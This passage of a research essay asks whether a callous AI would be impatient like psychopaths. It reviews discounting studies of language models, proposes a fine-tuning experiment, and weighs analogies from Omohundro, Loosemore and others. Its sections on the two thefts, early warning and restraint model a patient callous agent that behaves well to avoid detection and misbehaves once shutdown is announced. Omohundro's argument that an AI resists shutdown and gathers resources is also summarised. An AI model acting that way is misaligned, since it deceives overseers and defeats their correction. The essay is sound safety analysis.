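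Even if the researchers had measured impulsivity, the psychopathic version would have been a poor test. Its training set included agreement with "I am an impulsive person" and disagreement with a statement about always planning the week, so any recklessness could have come directly from those answers. The Machiavellian set has no statement about impulsiveness, so testing that version for impatience would have been much more informative.

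The training examples also included an instruction to simulate a personality profile for research, so some of the change may be role-play. Training on only very short answers made the models worse at following instructions in general, which would complicate any test of planning.

### How patient language models are

Several researchers have measured discounting in ordinary language models. The most detailed results come from *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (June 2026). Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues gave models a 27-question money questionnaire like the one West and colleagues used, compared the answers with earlier results from people, and also asked two of the models to answer as a heroin user.

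The last column of the table shows how much 100 dollars due in 100 days is worth now for each k, calculated with the hyperbolic formula.

| Model or group | k per day | Worth today |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $86 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $80 |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin user | 0.0025 | $80 |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin user | 0.0041 | $71 |
| People without heroin dependence | 0.013 | $43 |
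| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | $29 |

Every model had a k below 0.005. Even at 0.005, the 100 dollars would be worth about 67 dollars today, compared with about 43 dollars for the ordinary human participants. On this questionnaire, the language models were more patient than people.

The heroin role raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both models, not far short of the roughly twofold difference between the human groups. This is the best direct evidence that a model can pick up impatience along with a character. But people openly associate this role with impatience, so the result is only weak evidence of whether callousness would have the same effect.

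The models' patience also depended on how the researchers measured it. In a second test, they raised the later sum until the model switched from taking money now to waiting. Qwen3-4B's median k on this test was 0.018, which makes 100 dollars in 100 days worth only 36 dollars today. This made the model less patient than people, although it had been more patient than people on the first test.

Asking the models to reason before answering made the results stranger. Qwen3-4B preferred 31 dollars today to 620 dollars in a week, which implies a k above 2.7 per day. In the heroin role, Qwen3-8B instead chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, sometimes explaining that waiting would help with recovery. It once chose to wait 117 days for the same 54 dollars it could have had immediately.

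The larger model may have drawn on stories about people overcoming addiction, which emphasize self-control. If so, the traits a model gives a character depend on which stories the prompt leads it to draw on, and those stories can differ greatly from how such people actually behave. A model might likewise portray a callous character as a reckless criminal in one conversation and a patient tycoon in another.

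Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested 30 models on choices between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the prompt gave a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small model they studied most closely still chose the larger sum about half the time, mainly because it picked whichever option was listed first. The strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, chose sensibly at least 95% of the time.

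Without a deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year option 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88% of the time. When the later sum was 100,000 dollars, the figures were 81% and 62.5%. The hyperbolic formula implies that only someone with a k below about 0.0015 should wait for that sum, so these choices were very patient by human standards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a less consistent preference, taking the later sum 94% of the time when the prompt listed it second but only 17% when it came first.

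Other studies also find unstable preferences, especially in smaller or older models. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models by telling them to be either future-oriented or present-oriented and then offering them small sums at different delays. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini changed their choices roughly as instructed, and both also made patient choices when told to act as an AI. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented, and Grok-3 gave the same answer every time.

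*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, January 2026) found that Qwen3-4B required less compensation for longer delays, the opposite of discounting, even with reasoning switched on. The 8B version behaved more normally, requiring a larger reward for a longer wait.

Researchers can also change a model's patience directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a direction for time preference inside their small model, much like a persona vector. Adding it to the activations multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, but adding more of it made the model's writing worse. Buchanan and Foster (2026) showed in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that fine-tuning can give a model a chosen attitude to risk, a related preference. So even if a model picked up impatience along with callousness, developers might be able to remove the impatience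 separately.

### An experiment that would test the link

No published study appears to have made a language model callous and then measured its discounting. The methods already exist, and a good experiment could fine-tune several copies of the same model in different ways:

| Version | Training examples | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Callous | Indifference to other people, with nothing about time, risk or self-control | The main test |
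| Caring | The same situations with caring answers | Checks whether the direction of training matters |
| Neutral | The same format and length, on a subject such as food | Measures the effect of fine-tuning itself |
| Reckless | Impatience and carelessness that affect nobody else | Tests whether recklessness brings callousness |
| Callous and patient | Indifference to others and willingness to wait | Tests whether training can combine the two |

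The callous examples would need to be written so that they don't reveal how patient the character is. Even the Machiavellian questionnaire includes items that suggest foresight or calculation, such as wanting to be rich someday and cheating when there is little chance of being caught. To test the examples, people who don't know the purpose of the experiment could read them and guess how patient the character is. If their guesses agreed, the examples would contain clues about the character's patience.

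The researchers should not tell the model to play a role. They could follow Kaplan by training versions on different proportions of callous examples, from none to all, and testing each version with reasoning on and off. They should also repeat the training with different random seeds and include large models, since small ones may not have stable time preferences for the training to change.

Before measuring patience, the researchers would have to confirm that the training had worked. Nero and colleagues' social discounting task would be a good test, because it measures how much the model would give up for other people. The researchers should then ask the money questions in both orders and in several wordings, raising the later sum until the model switches to it.

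Who gets the money also matters, because a callous model that chooses badly on a user's behalf may be patient but not care about the user. The rewards should therefore count towards a goal of the model's own, such as its score in a game.

A change might be small enough to miss. If the neutral version had a k of 0.002 and callous training raised it by 1.6 times, as the heroin role did, the present value of 100 dollars in 100 days would fall only from 83 dollars to 76. Changing the order of the options would have a far larger effect in a model like Claude Sonnet 4.6.

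Discounting is also only one kind of shortsightedness. Newman's card game would test learning from punishment, and a multi-step puzzle would test planning. To test impulsive action, the researchers could give the model a computer task in which it should check for a backup before deleting files.

The possible results would mean different things:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The callous version is less patient than the neutral one, and the reckless version is less caring | The model treats the two traits as parts of one character |
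| The callous version is as patient as the neutral one | The model keeps the traits separate |
| The callous version is more patient | Training has brought out a schemer |
| All the versions become less patient than the original model | Fine-tuning has damaged the model or changed how it answers |
| The callous version is less patient only with reasoning off | The traits are linked, but reasoning overrides the effect |

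The callous and patient version would be especially useful if the first result occurred. If that version learned both traits easily, the link between callousness and impatience would be only a default, and ordinary commercial training might break it. If it kept reverting to impatience, the link would be stronger in the model than the original argument implies.

In a final stage, researchers could train the callous version by reinforcement learning on long tasks, then check whether it became more patient without becoming more caring. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily change a model's whole character. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that rewarding models for misbehaviour left the most extreme emergent misalignment near zero, although some models took harmful actions more often when working as agents.

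## What the comparison with psychopaths can support

Nobody appears to have made a language model callous and then measured its patience, so people often predict how an uncaring AI would behave by comparing it with psychopaths. Some reason that psychopaths ruin their own plans, so an uncaring AI would too, while others reason that psychopaths are dangerous, so an uncaring AI would be as well. Anyone who accepts one of these inferences and rejects the other needs a reason for treating them differently.

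### When an analogy carries over

In an argument from analogy, we observe that two things are alike in some ways and that one of them has a further feature, and we conclude that the other probably has it too. For example, in 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid thought it reasonable to suppose that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

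The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why counting similarities is a poor way to judge arguments from analogy. Some similarities are irrelevant. Having the same colour follows the same logical rules among swans as having the same length does among lines, but swans of the same colour gather in groups, and that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so. Other similarities count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that something might live on Mars, which is also cold. But cold makes life harder, so the microbes are better evidence for life on Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer and less like Antarctica, than for life there now.

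The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that when we infer from an analogy that two things share a further feature, the features they are known to share must be causally connected to it. She added that the analogy fails if the two things differ in something essential to that connection. Physicists used to understand heat by comparing it with a flowing fluid, but they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved as it flows.

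Hesse's causal rule may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted electricity. Franklin knew of no causal link between the 12 properties and the attraction, but his argument was good. Paul Bartha's 2010 version allows for such cases. It requires some clear connection between the shared features and the further one in the familiar case, and no known difference that would prevent the same kind of connection in the new case.

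### Two inferences from one comparison

The inference about self-defeat starts from the callousness that psychopaths and the AI share, so Bartha's first requirement is that callousness be connected to psychopaths' failures. The evidence for this is weak, since poor planning is associated mainly with disinhibition and hardly at all with meanness. If disinhibition causes most of the failures, an AI that shares only the callousness lacks their main cause.

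The inference from psychopaths to AI would be stronger if a single missing emotion made psychopaths both callous and shortsighted, as some psychologists think. But it would still depend on the AI's callousness having a similar origin. If an agent is callous because its reward leaves other people out, that omission has no effect on how it learns from losses. Developers also select agents for finishing long tasks, which works against self-defeating behavior.

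Callous and impulsive traits often occur together in people, so someone could instead argue from correlation alone, as Franklin did. Franklin's list was persuasive because it suggested that lightning and electricity were the same thing. An AI is not a human being, so a correlation among humans would need some way to carry over to it. Language models can acquire the correlation from their training text, but callous characters in that text may be reckless more or less often than callous people are in life.

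The inference about danger is better supported. A person who gives no weight to other people's welfare lacks one reason not to harm them. This is almost part of the definition of callousness, so it doesn't depend on human biology and should be true of a machine as well.

However, concern for others is only one reason people refrain from harm. They may also fear punishment, lack the opportunity, or want nothing that harming anyone would get them. Psychopathic people want things like money and respect, which they can often get at other people's expense. A chess program is harmless even though it cares about nobody. Byrnes expects superintelligence to be callous by default, but he writes in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that he is happy for ruthless AIs to play chess or design chips. The comparison therefore supports the conclusion that an uncaring AI is dangerous if it wants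 something that conflicts with people's interests and is able to act on it.

Psychopathic people also do harm for reasons other than callousness. Many of the highly psychopathic volunteers in Nero and colleagues' study admitted to reckless driving, which probably had more to do with disinhibition. Rates of crime and reoffending include harm from both causes, so they are a poor guide to how much harm a callous AI would do. Such an AI might do less harm than the rates suggest because it isn't reckless, or far more because it can plan.

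Psychopaths also disprove, without any analogy to AI, the claim that every intelligent mind will care about others, since a single intelligent person who doesn't care is a counterexample. This answers part of the question Gwern asked in 2012. This conclusion is more secure than either inference, but it doesn't show how likely an uncaring AI is.

### Comparing AI only with psychopaths who can plan

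Nerantzi starts with newspaper headlines such as "All AIs are psychopaths" and asks which AIs and which psychopaths they might describe. The AIs are rational agents, a standard textbook term from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig for agents that choose whatever action they expect to achieve their goals best. The psychopaths are the "subclinical" ones, who score as high as clinical psychopaths on Factor 1 but have only mildly raised scores on Factor 2. Nerantzi compares both with *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and self-interested person of economic theory.

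Nerantzi's comparison would assume what is in dispute if it were used as an argument about foresight. Nerantzi selects callous people who can plan and machines designed to plan, so the two groups are alike in planning because of how they were chosen. Someone else could compare impulsive prisoners with badly trained AIs and conclude that both defeat their own aims.

But Nerantzi's question is about criminal law. Courts generally hold psychopaths responsible for their crimes because psychopaths know what they are doing and can choose to obey the law. Most legal scholars think an AI could not be responsible, partly because it has no moral emotions. Nerantzi argues that anyone who gives this reason should apply it to psychopaths too, and that anyone who thinks rationality is enough to make psychopaths responsible can't exclude AIs merely for lacking guilt or compassion. The argument needs an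 example of someone who is rational but amoral, so subclinical psychopaths are a reasonable choice.

The purpose of the comparison also determines which differences matter. Nerantzi points out that AIs lack moral emotions because they are not sentient, as far as anyone can show, and so can't feel pleasure or pain. Psychopaths are sentient, but their moral emotions in particular are impaired. This difference can be set aside in a legal argument about consistency if the missing emotion is what matters for blame. It still matters when predicting behaviour, because whatever makes a person callous may have other effects on them that a machine would not share.

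We could justify the focus on subclinical psychopaths by showing separately that advanced AIs plan well. Some can finish tasks that take people a week, which is good evidence that they do. But then the evidence about AI would support the conclusion, and the comparison with psychopaths would add little.

Psychopaths might still help us imagine what a callous planner would be like. Nerantzi quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath who wrote from prison that there were many emotions he knew only through words, reading and imagination. This describes fairly well how a language model learns about emotions. Abbott's case is less useful for predicting what a callous planner would do, since his long criminal record suggests he had little foresight. Successful psychopaths would be more relevant, but the evidence about them is limited.

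### The "Gobbling Psychopath"

Some well-known warnings about AI depend little on what real psychopaths are like. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a goal-driven AI would try to prevent its own shutdown, copy itself to other machines and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. He wrote that, without explicit goals to the contrary, such an AI was "likely to behave like human sociopaths in their pursuit of resources."

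Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, called this imagined machine the "Gobbling Psychopath" and argued that it made no sense. The nanny of the title is a similar machine whose programmers tell it to maximise human happiness. It decides to put everyone, willing or not, on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure.

Loosemore objects that an AI clever enough to overpower humanity would know that its reasoning could go wrong, because its abstract concepts would be vague, its probabilities would contain errors, and it would have to cut some calculations short. If the programmers told the nanny that its plan resulted from a design mistake, it ought to take them seriously. It could ignore them only by assuming that its conclusions were beyond doubt, which Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. An AI that held this doctrine while knowing that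 it was fallible would contradict itself. Loosemore expected such an AI to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

This argument's main weakness is that it treats indifference as a mistake in reasoning. The nanny could agree that its programmers had meant something else and still have no goal of doing what they meant. Psychopaths are a counterexample. In research that Nerantzi cites, some explained that hitting a child is wrong because it isn't socially acceptable. They knew the rule but didn't seem to care about the child. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the researchers Loosemore criticised, had already made a related point in 2011, that people tend to imagine an AI as a separate spirit that reads its own code and corrects the programmers' mistakes, when the code determines what the AI wants.

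Loosemore's stronger argument was that people were drawing conclusions about all future AI from one kind of design. The warnings were based on a machine that reasons in explicit logical steps towards a fixed goal, and nobody had built a general intelligence that way. Human minds seem to balance huge numbers of weak influences at once, which makes them sensitive to context. Today's language models are closer to Loosemore's description of human minds, and a good one would easily recognise that people asking for happiness don't mean a compulsory dopamine drip.

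Byrnes's version of the warning avoids some of this criticism because it exempts AIs that mainly imitate people. But both Byrnes and Omohundro reason from how goal-seeking machines work, not from facts about psychopaths, and then use the word "sociopath" to describe the result. Proof that most psychopaths were harmless would therefore not weaken either argument.

### Whether the same process is at work

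The comparison can also run from machines to people. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, ask when an experiment on an AI can teach psychiatrists something about a human disorder. Their standards are useful here because both directions depend on the same thing, a process that people and machines share. They propose three criteria:

- **Cause.** Researchers must compare the machine with an identical copy that did not go through whatever is supposed to have changed it.
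- **Alternatives.** They must rule out explanations that involve no human process at all.
- **Correspondence.** The results must match one theory of the human process and conflict with its rivals.

For a language model, the most important alternative explanation is that it is extrapolating from its training text. In one experiment, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading stories about traumatic events, and its score fell after a relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber asked models from three other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts. All three correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4 may have entered a state like anxiety, or it may have written the answers that usually follow such a story, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

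Schulz and Scheuber then examined 43 published studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them. None met all three criteria. Most had compared the machine with an identical copy, but no study of a model trained on text had used a test to rule out extrapolation.

Similar behaviour is weak evidence of a shared process even in animals. Dogs given electric shocks they can't escape will later fail to escape shocks they could. One theory, which psychologists held for decades, is that the dogs have learned that nothing they do will help. Another theory is that passivity is the normal response to long-lasting shocks, and animals that can stop the shocks learn to overcome it. Both theories predicted the same behaviour. Researchers found evidence for the second by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that could end their shocks by turning a wheel.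 The rats still learned to turn it, but a day later, in a new task, they were as passive as rats that had never had any control.

The same care would be needed if a model trained to be callous also became reckless. Schulz and Scheuber suggest testing a "told copy," the original model given the training examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them. If the told copy became just as reckless, the callous model might only be continuing a familiar kind of story.

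Researchers could look for the human theory that fits best only if the told copy behaved differently. They could make the model review each loss before it chose again, roughly like the forced pause in Newman's card game. If it then stopped in time, that would favour Newman's attention-based explanation. If it described the losses accurately but carried on, that would fit better with the low-fear hypothesis.

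A reckless AI poses the same safety problem whether or not its recklessness comes from the same process as in people. The process matters if anyone plans to rely on recklessness to contain a callous model. If the model is reckless because it is following a familiar story, a prompt that evokes a different story might end the recklessness immediately.

### A worked example: two thefts

Suppose an agent works with a partner and earns 1 point at every step for cooperating. It occasionally gets a chance to steal. If it commits a small theft, it gains 10 points and the partner loses 20. If it commits a large one, it gains 30 and the partner loses 60. After any theft, the partner leaves and the agent earns nothing more.

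Cooperating forever is worth 1 / (1 − γ). The table compares this with what each theft is worth to three agents. The caring agent gives the partner's points the same weight as its own.

| Agent | Cooperating | Small theft | Large theft | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No care, γ = 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 30 | Takes either |
| No care, γ = 0.95 | 20 | 10 | 30 | Refuses the small one, takes the large one |
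| Equal care, γ = 0.95 | At least 20 | −10 | −30 | Refuses both |

The caring agent would refuse both thefts at any discount factor, because the partner would lose more from each than the agent would gain. The impatient callous agent steals at the first opportunity, which reveals that it is callous. The patient callous agent behaves exactly like the caring one until a large enough theft becomes possible, so an observer can't tell the two apart from a long record of refusing small thefts.

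If the patient agent knows that a large opportunity is coming, it has even more reason to behave well. Cooperating for ten steps and then committing the large theft is worth about 26 points to it now, compared with 10 for committing the small theft immediately. The impatient agent values the same plan at about 8 points, so it still commits the small theft.

### Early warning and restraint

An uncaring AI that wasn't shortsighted would therefore give people no early warning. How much this matters depends on what people would do with a warning. Suppose each step brings a 10% chance of a small opportunity and a 1% chance of a large one. About 10 in 11 of the impatient agent's first thefts are small, so the partner loses about 24 points on average from its first theft. The partner always loses 60 points from the patient agent's first theft. If the developers permanently withdraw the model after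 one theft, the impatient agent does much less harm.

But suppose they replace it with an identical copy that cares only about its own rewards. Over 100 steps, the impatient copies will take about ten small opportunities and one large one, and their partners will lose 260 points in total. The patient copies will take only the large one, and their partners will lose 60. Shortsightedness is therefore useful as a warning only if somebody acts on it, and otherwise it leads to more thefts.

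Developers may be better placed to act on such a warning than the police. Arresting one dishonest person doesn't stop anyone else with the same character. If a thousand copies of a model are at work, a petty theft by one is evidence about all the others, and the developers can withdraw or retrain them together.

Patience also makes a callous agent easier to deter. The impatient agent refuses the large theft only if cooperation yields more than 6 points per step, while the patient agent refuses it at anything above 1.5. A modest amount of care is also more effective in a patient agent. If an agent gives its partner's losses a weight of w, the large theft is worth 30 − 60w to it. When cooperation yields the original 1 point per step, and leaving aside what the partner gains from cooperating, the patient agent refuses once w is above about 0.17, and the impatient agent only above about 0.42.

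This restraint lasts only while the agent expects cooperation to continue and the temptation stays small enough. With γ = 0.95, the agent will take even the small theft if it learns that the partnership has 13 steps or fewer left, because cooperating for that long is worth less than 10 points. Announcing a shutdown in advance could therefore cause the misconduct that the agent had been avoiding. A more patient agent resists larger temptations, but even with γ = 0.99, it would steal if the gain were more than 100 points.

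By contrast, the caring agent in this example refuses to steal because the theft would harm the partner, so it would also refuse on the last day. An observer who could see only its behaviour would have to wait until that day to be sure of this.

### Callous people in positions of power

Althaus and Baumann (2020) raise a similar concern about patience in harmful leaders. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, they examine people with very high levels of psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism or sadism, with Hitler, Mao and Stalin as their main examples. They argue that people who score high on Factor 1 and low on Factor 2 are "probably more dangerous than humans scoring high on both factors."

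Part of their reasoning is that callous people with good impulse control are hard to detect. Such people rarely see a therapist or get convicted, and the cleverest can lie on questionnaires or pretend to be kinder than they are. Many dictators presented themselves as selfless visionaries. Films and news reports concentrate on impulsive killers with long criminal records, who are easy to detect, and this may give people a false sense of security.

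The argument is plausible, but the evidence is limited. No one interviewed these dictators to assess them for psychopathy, and as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge, historians may be quicker to see dark traits in leaders who did great harm. Political instability and extreme ideologies also contributed to the atrocities. We have no comparison group of equally callous but impulsive people who reached similar positions, so we can't measure how much difference self-control made.

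Althaus and Baumann also list recklessness as a danger. A leader who enjoys taking risks could turn a crisis between nuclear powers into a war, or ignore warning signs while developing a powerful AI. Shortsightedness may therefore limit harm mainly by keeping people from gaining power, and become a danger once they have it. A person usually has to impress others for years before they can command an army. An AI might not have to earn its position, because a company could give a new agent control of its servers on the first day. If that agent were callous and impulsive, its impatience would not have kept it from gaining power, and it could do serious damage before anyone recognized the danger.

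Althaus and Baumann recommend training environments that reward cooperative and trustworthy behaviour, to keep artificial agents from developing similar traits. The two thefts suggest that this could fail if training offered only small temptations and punished every theft. The patient callous agent would then earn as much reward as the caring one, so training would not select for either. As with staged safety tests, adding large temptations would help only if the agent believed they were real. Developers would also need ways to find out why an agent refuses to steal, such as examining its internal activations or testing whether it will give up points for a partner who can never return the favour.
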